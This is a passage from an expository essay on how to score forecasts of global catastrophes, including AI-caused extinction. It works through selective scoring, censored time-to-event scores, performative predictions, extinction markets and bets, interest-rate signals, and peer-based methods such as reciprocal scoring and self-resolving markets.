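This is what someone who believed p\* would expect if scoring were certain. Under a strictly proper rule, that person does best by reporting p\*, so the forecaster does too. The odds she reports are the odds she believes multiplied by r₁/r₀.

If B thinks the institute has a 10% chance of scoring him after a catastrophe and is certain to score him otherwise, his best report is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.8), or 2.4%. Under the Brier score, he expects a penalty of 0.020 for reporting 2.4% and 0.045 for reporting 20%. The table gives the best reports for both experts, assuming the institute always scores them if there is no catastrophe.

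| Chance of a score after a catastrophe | A's best report | B's best report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.25% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row applies to human extinction. When r₁ = 0, anyone who thinks survival is at all possible scores best by reporting zero, so an organiser learns nothing from the answers.

Lerch and colleagues give a more general version, which they credit to Gneiting and Ranjan. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by multiplying their probability for each outcome by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Forecasters therefore have an incentive to report a higher probability of disaster than they believe when the organiser gives disasters extra weight, and a lower one when the organiser may not be around to score a disaster.

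Dividing each score by its chance of being given makes honest reporting the best strategy again. B's penalty after a catastrophe would be ten times as large, but he would receive it only a tenth of the time, so r₁ cancels out of his expected penalty and his best report is again 20%. This works only if B and the organiser agree about r₁. If the organiser divides by 10% but B thinks the chance of a score is only 1%, his best report is still 2.4%. The penalties also grow quickly as r₁ shrinks. With one chance in a thousand of a score, the organiser would have to collect a thousand times the normal penalty from people who had just lived through a catastrophe. At r₁ = 0 the method fails because it requires dividing by zero, and no penalty, however large, can affect B's report if it will never be collected.

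### Questions that close early

A question about whether an event will happen by 2100 can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can't resolve "no" until 2100. Scoring only the resolved questions before then favours forecasters who give high probabilities.

Suppose 100 unrelated questions of this kind open at the start of 2026, and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the 75 years. By the end of 2035, two or three will probably have closed, all as "yes". On the closed questions, a forecaster who correctly said 20% every time has a Brier score of 0.64, and one who said 95% every time has 0.0025. In the formula, r₀ is zero until 2100, so a forecaster who cares only about scores received before then does best by reporting 100%.

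Grouping the closed questions by forecast, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* recommends, doesn't help, because the data are missing the cases where the event didn't happen. Every closed question with a forecast of 20% resolved as "yes", so a perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have greatly underestimated the risk.

The organiser can ask for the probability that an event will happen by each of several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2050, and score every question on each date, including those whose event hasn't happened. This is better than waiting until 2100.

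### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

Statisticians call an observation censored if they know only that the event hadn't happened by a certain time. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) uses a simulation to show what goes wrong when an evaluator leaves out censored cases. The simulation generated failure times for 10,000 products. Each product failed after three stages of random length, which averaged three months, two months and one month.

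Five simulated forecasters gave a probability distribution for each failure time, with lower scores for better forecasts. The best informed knew how long the first two stages had lasted and how the third usually behaved. Two others also knew the lengths of the first two stages but misjudged the third. One thought it averaged half a month, so her forecasts were too early, and the other thought it averaged three months, so his were too late. Of the remaining two, one knew only the length of the first stage and the other knew only the overall pattern.

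| Forecaster | All products | Only failures by month 4 | Threshold-weighted, to month 6 | Threshold-weighted, to month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Same information, too early | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Same information, too late | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |
| Knows the first stage | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Knows the overall pattern | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |

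About 21% of the products failed by month 4. The forecaster who was biased towards early dates beat the best-informed one when only those products were scored. Products that fail early tend to be those whose third stage was unusually short, so scoring only them makes her biased forecasts seem well informed.

The threshold-weighted score puts the best-informed forecaster first again. It resembles the score that Lerch and colleagues used for extreme values, with dates in place of sizes. Let F(s) be the stated probability that the event will happen by time s, let t be the time when it happens, and let τ be the time of scoring. The score is

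∫₀^τ (1{s ≥ t} − F(s))² ds

where 1{s ≥ t} is 1 if the event has happened by time s and 0 if it hasn't. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every date until the time of scoring and ignores everything later.

In a version with three dates, a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028 and 45% by the end of 2029. The organiser scores her at the end of 2029. If the event hasn't happened by then, her score is 0.1² + 0.25² + 0.45² = 0.275. If it happens during 2028, her score is 0.1² + 0.75² + 0.55² = 0.875. Neither score depends on what happens after 2029.

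The score has to ignore dates after the scoring date, τ, even if the event happens before then. Some medical statisticians use a similar score that counts the whole forecast if the event has happened by τ and only the part up to τ if it hasn't. This version penalises probability placed on dates after τ only when the event happens by τ, so it favours early forecasts. When Taggart and colleagues applied it after two months, the early-biased forecaster again scored better than the best-informed one, by 0.005 to 0.007.

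The scoring date can still change the ranking of imperfect forecasters. The forecaster whose forecasts were too late did better than the one who knew only the first stage when scored up to month 6, but worse when scored up to month 12. An organiser should therefore announce the scoring dates before anyone forecasts.

### Asking for a date

Some forecasters prefer naming a date to giving a probability for every year. What that date represents determines whether anyone can score it early.

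Quantiles cause no difficulty. A 1% quantile is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 1% chance of having happened. If B's 20% were spread over 2026 to 2100 as a constant yearly risk, his 1% date would be in May 2029. A's would be about 750 years away. The score that Taggart and colleagues recommend replaces any date after the time of scoring with the time of scoring. The penalty for a 1% quantile is 0.01 times the gap in years if the forecast date is earlier than the event, and 0.99 times the gap if it is later.

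If an organiser scores both experts at the end of 2035 and no catastrophe has happened, B's penalty is 0.066 and A's is zero. If a catastrophe happens at the start of 2030, B's penalty is 0.006 and A's is 5.94. But if the organiser had asked for a 10% date, B would have named 2061. Scoring in 2035 could not distinguish that from A's answer, so both would get the same score.

An organiser can't properly score a forecast's mean, or expected date, from censored data. One forecaster might give a 90% chance that an event will happen in exactly one year and a 10% chance that it will happen in 20 years. Another gives the same 90% but puts the remaining 10% on year 60. Their expected dates are 2.9 and 6.9 years away. Both are within ten years, yet nothing that happens in those ten years can show which forecaster is right, because their forecasts differ only about what comes later. Both medians are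 one year, which the organiser can score. Taggart and colleagues prove in general that no score based on censored data can reward the right mean.

Any chance that an event will never happen makes its expected date infinite, so the mean is useless. Threshold-weighted scores still work, because in 2035 an event that will never happen looks the same as one that will happen later. A forecaster needs to state only the probability of the event by each date up to 2035.

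Taggart and colleagues also applied their score to flood forecasts on an Australian river system. On 665 occasions, two forecasting systems predicted when the river would pass certain levels during the next week. On more than 81% of those occasions, the river didn't reach even the lowest flood level in time, yet they could still use the score to tell that one system was better. However, their data covered eight locations and included some floods, while forecasters of global catastrophes have only one world to observe and, so far, no such catastrophes in their data.

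The method also requires the organiser to know on the scoring date whether the event has happened. Extinction breaks this condition because the organiser would be dead. Scoring forecasts every year instead of once in 2100 wouldn't help, since each yearly question about extinction would still have r₁ = 0.

### Four quiet years

Asking for probabilities by date lets an organiser compare A and B before 2100, although the comparison is very weak at first. Suppose each expert thinks the risk is the same every year from the start of 2026. A then gives a 99.995% probability of no catastrophe by the end of 2029, and B gives 98.8%. If none happens by then, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 1.012, so someone who started with even odds on the two experts would end up at 50.3% for A. Even the whole century without a catastrophe would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.25.

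B should also revise his forecast as time passes. After four years without a catastrophe, his forecast probability of one by 2100 falls from 20% to 19%, because less time remains for one to happen. If he still says 20% in 2030, he must have become more worried about the remaining years.

The result depends heavily on when B expects the danger. If he put half of his 20% before 2030, perhaps because he expects AI to advance very quickly, four quiet years would shift the odds towards A by about 11%. An organiser who had only his number for 2100 couldn't tell how much those four years should count against him.

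### Late payment and annulled questions

Delay can distort a forecast even if everyone survives to be paid. Suppose the organiser settles B's contract as soon as the question closes, and B would give up 3% a year to have money sooner. At the start of 2026, a payment due at the end of 2100 is worth 11 cents on the dollar to him. If a catastrophe is equally likely in any year, a payment when it happens is worth 40 cents on average. The "yes" score therefore matters 3.6 times as much to him as the "no" score. Replacing r₁/r₀ in the formula with this ratio makes his best report 48%. A's best report rises from 0.1% to 0.36%.

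B's impatience raises his report, while the danger that no one will be left to pay him lowers it. If he also thinks there is only a 10% chance of payment after a catastrophe, his best report is about 8%. A reader couldn't tell from that figure that he believed 20% without knowing both how impatient he was and how likely he thought payment was.

Settling every contract on the same date removes the effect of impatience, because the delay reduces the value of both payments by the same proportion. But the delay also weakens the incentive. A penalty of $1,000 at the end of 2100 would matter to B about as much as $109 in 2026, and he might not care much about money that only his heirs will receive or owe.

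Annulled questions fit the same formula. If a judge is equally likely to annul a question whichever way the event turns out, then r₁ = r₀ and forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. So an annulment rate of 8%, like the one on Metaculus, needn't distort anyone's forecast. Annulments can distort forecasts when they depend on the outcome. For example, a question about deaths from an epidemic might rely on a health ministry that would stop publishing figures in a severe outbreak. If the chance of annulment is 40% when the epidemic happens and 5% when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected score by reporting 14%. The question writer can reduce this bias by naming a second source, or by stating that the question resolves as "yes" if the epidemic stops the figures from appearing.

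### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also change the event it predicts, in which case it is called performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that Covid-19 cases will rise. If the forecast persuades a government to bring in social distancing, cases may fall, and the forecast will look wrong because people acted on it.

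Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast correct if it matches the probability of the event after people have reacted to it. Sometimes no forecast can do this. Suppose governments will impose strict controls on a technology if B's forecast is at least 10%, and the controls would cut the risk from 20% to 2%. If B reports 10% or more, the risk falls to 2%, and if he reports less, it stays at 20%, so no forecast he could give would be correct. He gets his best expected Brier score by reporting exactly 10%, the lowest forecast that triggers the controls, although the risk is never 10%.

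B can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, 20% without controls and 2% with them. If his forecast affects the risk only by influencing the controls, both numbers remain correct whatever governments do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it forecasts temperatures for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions.

Scoring the two forecasts creates another problem, because only one will ever be tested. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. She announces a terrible jam there, so everyone takes Route B. She gets a good score for her forecast of traffic on Route B, and nobody finds out that she was wrong about Route A.

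Forecasters of catastrophes could have a similar motive to exaggerate. Suppose the true risk is 3% without controls and 2% with them, and a minister will impose controls only if they cut the risk by at least 10 percentage points. If a forecaster reports both risks honestly, the minister does nothing and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.029. If the forecaster instead claims that the risk without controls is 15%, the minister imposes them and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.020. The score improves because the outcome is easier to predict when the risk is lower, and the false 15% forecast is never scored because it applies only if there are no controls.

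Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, and they discuss several ways round it:

- The minister can pay the forecaster a share of the benefit from the decision. She then gains nothing by steering the minister towards a worse choice, although she may still have little reason to make her numbers exact. If the minister knows that the options differ in value by at least a certain amount, adding a small, strictly proper score can fix that too.
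- An organiser can compare the forecasts with how often the event happened in many similar cases. For the Brier score this requires at least two cases under each policy.
- The minister can choose the policy at random, using known probabilities, and the organiser can divide each score by the probability of the policy that came up. This works as long as every policy has some chance.

The last two won't work for a global catastrophe, because there is only one world and no sensible government would use a lottery to decide whether to control a deadly technology just to keep a forecaster honest. Sharing the benefit is more promising, but the forecaster would have to trust that someone could measure the benefit and pay her, which leads back to r₁.

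### Why extinction markets misprice

Prediction markets pay traders according to what happens, so they have the same weakness as scores. Traders who planned to hold their contracts until 2100 would pay nothing for one that pays $1 if humans are extinct by then, even if they all thought extinction was likely, because nobody could spend the dollar. They would value a contract that pays $1 if humans survive the same as an ordinary promise of $1 in 2100.

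The standard theory of asset prices leads to the same conclusion. In the model used in *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the price of an asset is the expected value of M × Y, where Y is what the asset pays and M measures how much people value an extra unit of consumption when the asset pays compared with now. M is zero after extinction, so a payment that comes only after extinction adds nothing to the price.

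A smaller catastrophe can push the price in either direction. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors might be poor and value an extra dollar three times as much as they would otherwise. If the exchange also had a 50% chance of surviving to pay them, traders who believed the risk was 20% would price the "yes" side at about 27% of the combined price of "yes" and "no". This is the selective-scoring formula with r₁/r₀ replaced by 3 × 0.5.

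Extinction contracts may still trade above zero. A speculator might buy at two cents, hoping to sell at five to someone more worried, but the price would then reflect her guess about other traders. Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is too high. If "yes" trades at five cents, someone who buys "no" for 95 cents and waits 75 years for her dollar makes about 0.07% a year.

### Bets that pay in advance

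Two people can bet on the end of the world if the pessimist is paid first, since nobody could collect afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will wipe out humanity, and gives the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. Yudkowsky or his heirs will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

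It is tempting to conclude that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom above 50% and Caplan put it below. That would be right only if money now and money in 2030 were worth the same, apart from inflation. The bet is also a 13-year loan. If both men can borrow and lend at a real interest rate of i (the rate after inflation), Yudkowsky can expect to gain if his probability of doom is above

1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2

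and Caplan can expect to gain if his is below it.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

$100 invested at 5.5% a year doubles in 13 years, so Caplan described the deal as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%." Someone who could otherwise borrow only on a credit card might accept Yudkowsky's side without believing in doom. Yudkowsky also had another motive, since the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to use Caplan's record of winning bets to help the world survive.

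Bets over shorter periods are more informative. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet in which the optimist paid €10,000 in 2024 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation. The real interest rate is about 20% a year, which is very expensive for anyone who expects to repay the loan. With ordinary interest rates of 2%, the break-even chance of extinction is 46%. But because the money went to a campaign, Colbourn could also accept at a lower probability if he thought a donation in 2024 would do much more good than one in 2028. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that Caplan later made a similar deal with Colbourn, paying $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Caplan expects to double his money in less than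 four years.

In these bets, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to keep enough money to repay him. But the pessimist gains only if she does something worthwhile with the money before the catastrophe. If she keeps it in the bank to cover the debt, she gains almost nothing from being right.

A and B could also make such a bet, with the debt cancelled if the catastrophe happens. At a real interest rate of 2%, A could turn $100 into $442 over 75 years, so she would want at least that much back. B would promise up to $552, since he sees only an 80% chance of having to repay. Any amount between $442 and $552 would suit both, but that range corresponds to interest rates between 2.0% and 2.3% a year. Their 200-fold disagreement about the end of the century makes a difference of only 0.3 percentage points of interest, which a small difference in how easily A and B can borrow would obscure.

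### What interest rates can reveal

If people who expect doom want to borrow, a market full of them should push up interest rates for everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) develop this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. Their starting point is the Ramsey rule, a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is how strongly people prefer to consume now instead of later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing they are to shift consumption between years. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so faster growth raises r. They also have less reason to save if they may not be alive later, so extinction risk raises ρ and therefore r.

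With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly cites the low 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as a sign that artificial general intelligence isn't close.

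The argument works best against a prediction of explosive growth or a very high risk of extinction. It is little help in judging A or B. Even if B's catastrophe were extinction, a risk of 0.3% a year would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the interest rate, and A's risk would add almost nothing. Nobody knows accurately enough what the rate would be without AI to detect a difference that small.

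The prediction that growth raises rates also has exceptions, some of which Chow and colleagues describe themselves. Uncertainty about growth can lower rates because people save more when the future could turn out badly. In one version of the model, the interest rate falls by half the variance of growth when σ is 1. If AI raised expected growth from 1% to 5% but also raised its standard deviation from near zero to 30 percentage points, the higher growth would add 4 points to the interest rate and the uncertainty would subtract 4.5. Growth might also not reduce the value of extra money if it brought new goods that people were eager to buy, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. These exceptions don't weaken the link between extinction risk and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth"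 is not really one thing.

A model by the economist Caleb Maresca gives the opposite result. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, bond yields can be low even when investors expect AI to transform the economy.

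Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields moved around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term US yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted at least 15 trading days. In their simple model, this means a typical release led investors to expect slower growth, or to lower their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.13 percentage points, or some of both. The change in probability is hard to believe as the whole explanation, because 15 such reductions would add up to about 2 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2%.

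Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and again found that yields fell, mainly around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast. This counts against the simple Ramsey rule, under which faster progress should raise yields, and fits Maresca's model better. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, finds that yields moved in opposite directions after the release of open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Investors seem to react to AI news, but economists don't yet agree on what the reaction means.

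A clear rise in interest rates would also be hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi show that, in their model, "doom" and "bliss" affect asset prices in exactly the same way, because investors who expect either human extinction or an end to all scarcity see little point in owning assets afterwards. If real interest rates jumped to 10%, a government could conclude that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected extinction or abundance.

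## Scoring forecasters against one another when there is no outcome

Intersubjective scoring compares forecasters' answers with each other instead of with an outcome, so an organiser who can't wait until 2100 can pay everyone within weeks. Expert B then doesn't have to consider whether anyone will survive to score him, or how much he will care about money in 75 years. The method also works for questions that no event could settle, such as how many deaths a law would have prevented. But it pays people to predict each other's answers, so they will report what they believe only if they expect other people's answers to match their own.

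### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with good records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and her payment decreases as the squared difference between her prediction and that median increases. If she predicts 3% and the median is 5%, her penalty is (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0004.

Let m be the other group's median, which she doesn't know when she reports q. Her expected penalty is

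E[(q − m)²] = Var(m) + (q − E[m])²

Var(m) measures her uncertainty about the median, and her report doesn't affect it, so she does best by reporting E[m], the average of the medians she considers possible. That report is her honest forecast only if E[m] equals her own probability. This requires her to think that the other group is about as well informed and sensible as she is, and as likely to be above her number as below it.

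A forecaster also has to expect the other group to make an effort. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match and nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If Anna and Charlie write zero, for instance, Bob loses the prize by writing 500 million. Suppose the prize is $1,000 each and the modelling takes $200 worth of each person's time. Then each person is $200 better off if they all write zero than if they all do the modelling.

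Karger and colleagues exclude the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know at least one person will, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume everyone believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer, which is a form of the common prior assumption. An answer of zero can then never win, because it won't match Anna's.

This argument has a gap if Bob expects Charlie to write zero. Bob then can't win whatever he does, so he may as well save himself $200 of work. One conscientious person matters even less in the version with two groups, because she can barely move a median of twelve forecasts. Forecasters there have a reason to do the work only if they expect most of the other group to do it, which is a good reason to recruit people with strong records who care about their reputations.

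Some forecasters may also have information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who finds a relevant article in a language few people read. She might ignore it, because it won't affect the other group's median if nobody there has seen it. They suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But whoever finds it must persuade enough teammates to move the median, which could be difficult for a biologist whose evidence is a laboratory method too dangerous to post on a message board.

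Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping the teams anonymous or by scoring people against several other teams.

### The pull towards what everyone already knows

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize. If the true quantity is θ, her forecast is f and the average of the other forecasts is f̄, her satisfaction is

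U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α is how much a forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(e) is the burden of her effort. Each forecaster receives independent evidence, which becomes more precise with effort. She does best by reporting her own estimate, and a larger prize makes her work harder.

The model assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. Suppose instead that everyone has read a report predicting 100 million pandemic deaths, and that each person also has private evidence that deserves as much weight as the report. Dana's private evidence points to 300 million, so she believes 200 million. If she is right, other people's private evidence will point to 200 million on average. After combining it with the report, they will believe about 150 million, so Dana should report 150 million even though she believes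 200 million.

The others can reason the same way. If they all shift their forecasts towards the report as Dana did, she should expect an average of 125 million and submit that instead. If people care only about matching each other, this continues until everyone submits 100 million and the forecasts no longer contain any private evidence. If they care about the truth as much as the prize (α = π), Dana submits 167 million. Karger and colleagues cite a general version of this result, which Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014. When two people are paid for similar answers, their equilibrium answers reveal only what is common knowledge between them.

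The organiser of a survey about catastrophes should worry about this, because most experts will have seen the same few published estimates. An expert with new evidence that the risk is higher would have a financial reason to leave most of it out of their forecast.

### A randomised test

Karger and colleagues tested whether people make worse forecasts when the organiser scores them against other forecasters. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as the oil price, the number of new Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, participants gave a median and four other percentiles.

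The organisers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In one, the five participants whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes each won $100. In the reciprocal condition, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, the organisers drew five winners at random. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

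The errors in the table are group medians, standardised so that the control group's mean is zero. More negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

| Condition | Forecasters | Error of median forecasts | Error across all five percentiles | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
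| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Both kinds of scoring beat the control condition. On the main measure, the error of the median forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40), but it did slightly worse across all five percentiles (p = 0.03). The main result doesn't establish that the methods are equally good. If we compare means instead of medians, scoring against outcomes improved accuracy by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

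The reciprocal group didn't seem especially good at guessing what superforecasters would say. Their median forecast for new cases in India was about 122,000, compared with 118,000 in the group scored against outcomes and 75,000 among the superforecasters. They probably just tried to be accurate, as the instructions had told them to. The experiment shows that people will work for a prize based on a respected panel's forecasts, but not whether two groups of peers would forecast honestly if scored against each other, because the organisers never scored the participants against a second group like their own.

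### Thirteen pandemic policies

A second study did use two groups. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters and asked how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year. The forecasters then estimated the number of deaths under 11 separate policies and two combinations of policies, assuming that the government introduced each one immediately. They worked alone for four days, then discussed the questions within their teams for the rest of the two-week study. The organisers paid each person according to the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

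The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest effect from combining compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020 according to the pooled forecasts. They expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to have almost no effect that year.

Nobody can check these estimates directly, since the policies never took effect in that form. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. That research likewise placed bans on large gatherings among the less effective measures, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. These comparisons are loose because the studies defined the policies differently.

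The forecasts of total deaths can be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, and at least half the forecasters gave no more than a 5% chance to a toll above 300,000, but it had reached almost 317,000 by late September. One pandemic is too little evidence to call these forecasters badly calibrated, but it shows that two separate teams can agree closely on which policies would work while many of their members greatly underestimate the death toll.

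In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. One reason, given by seven participants, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The teams couldn't talk to each other, but they had similar backgrounds and could read the same epidemiological models, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between people using different information.

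### Markets that resolve themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to make the person who sets the standard better informed than the people being scored. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and make a single report of their own. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecaster's report, r, then takes the place of the outcome. If the previous report was q₀ and a forecaster changed it to q, she receives

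r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

A forecaster's reward is the amount by which she improved the log score, averaged as if the event had probability r, the market's final forecast. Suppose Priya raises the forecast from 5% to 10%. If the market ends at 12%, she earns 0.12 ln 2 + 0.88 ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.036. If it ends at 4%, she loses about 0.024. Her expected reward is highest when she reports her expected value of the final forecast.

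A forecaster who is scored against the final forecast could try to influence it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, a market stands at 50% and the first forecaster's evidence lowers her own estimate to 49%. The second and last forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first reports 99% as though her evidence supported it, the second believes her and also reports about 99%. Before the previous forecast's score is subtracted, the first forecaster's score is −0.055, compared with −0.693 if she reports honestly (higher is better).

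To remove the temptation to lie, the organiser pays the last k people a flat fee and scores only those who reported before them. The evidence from the last k people gradually outweighs any lie told by someone who is scored. The market stops at a random point, so nobody knows whether they will be among the last k. An organiser who wants to score 40 people on average and sets k at 10 would end the market with a probability of 1/50 after each report.

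The number of later forecasters needed depends on how much each one knows. Suppose each has an independent clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 of them are enough to guarantee that the final forecast Priya expects is within one percentage point of her belief, even if she lies. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, 149 are needed. One percentage point is far too coarse for someone who believes the probability is 0.1%. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 percentage points requires 41 forecasters with the better clues or 375 with the weaker ones. These are upper limits, so fewer might be enough in practice.

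Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does strictly best by being honest if everyone else is honest and believes that the others are too. Everyone repeating the same number is also an equilibrium, but everyone after the first forecaster earns nothing from it, so it should tempt people less than the lazy equilibrium in Anna, Bob and Charlie's contest.

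The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment and have a common prior. Their evidence must also be independent given the true answer. If two forecasters rely on the same flawed study, the second adds less information than the market's rules assume. This is likely in a field where hundreds of people have read the same few papers. The paper is purely theoretical and calls experiments the most important next step.

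### Noisy outcomes and surprisingly common answers

Sometimes an organiser has an imperfect substitute for the outcome. Suppose a panel will decide whether an outbreak came from a laboratory, and it wrongly blames a laboratory for 10% of natural outbreaks and misses 20% of laboratory ones. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows how to correct scores for such errors when their rates are known.

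Let e₀ be the chance of a false alarm, e₁ the chance of a miss, and S₁ and S₀ the forecaster's ordinary penalties if the true answer is yes or no. The corrected penalties are

- ((1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if the panel says yes
- ((1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁)/(1 − e₀ − e₁) if it says no.

A forecaster who says 30% would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the outbreak came from a laboratory and 0.09 if it didn't. Her corrected scores are 0.604 if the panel blames a laboratory and 0.033 if it doesn't. If the outbreak came from a laboratory, the panel has an 80% chance of saying so, and her expected score is 0.8 × 0.604 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.49. If it was natural, her expected score is 0.09. Both match the scores she would get if the panel were always right.

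When there is no panel, Liu and Chen use another forecaster's report as the noisy outcome and estimate its error rates from many questions. Their method also requires knowing whether most answers are yes or no. On data from a forecasting competition, their scores came close to participants' true average Brier scores. The method assumes each person makes errors at the same rate on every question and that different people's errors are independent, given the truth. For global catastrophes, nobody has a set of past "yes" cases from which to estimate how often experts miss them.

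*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that asked people how much confidence to place in scientific claims and gave more weight to predictions with better surrogate scores. The paper acknowledges that, without the true answers, little can be said about whether this method found the best experts.

A simpler proxy score replaces the outcome with an estimate, such as the average of other people's forecasts. If the average is 4%, a forecaster who reports 7% gets a penalty of (0.07 − 0.04)² = 0.0009. Proxy scoring has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring, because honesty is her best strategy only if she expects the proxy to equal her own probability on average.

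Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Everyone answers a question and predicts the share of people who will give each answer. Suppose the question is whether the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is above 5%. Thirty per cent of people say yes, but everyone predicted 20%. Each person who said yes receives ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and each person who said no ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. If the predictions differ, the rule uses their geometric mean. Everyone also loses points for predicting the shares inaccurately, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.03 here.

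This method encourages honesty if people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who is worried about AI will then expect more people to be worried than the average person does, so she will think others underestimate how many people answer "yes". Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But AI experts may already know from published surveys how opinion divides. If everyone correctly predicts that 30% will answer "yes", both answers earn ln 1 = 0, so the payment gives nobody a reason to be honest.

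### More activity without much more accuracy

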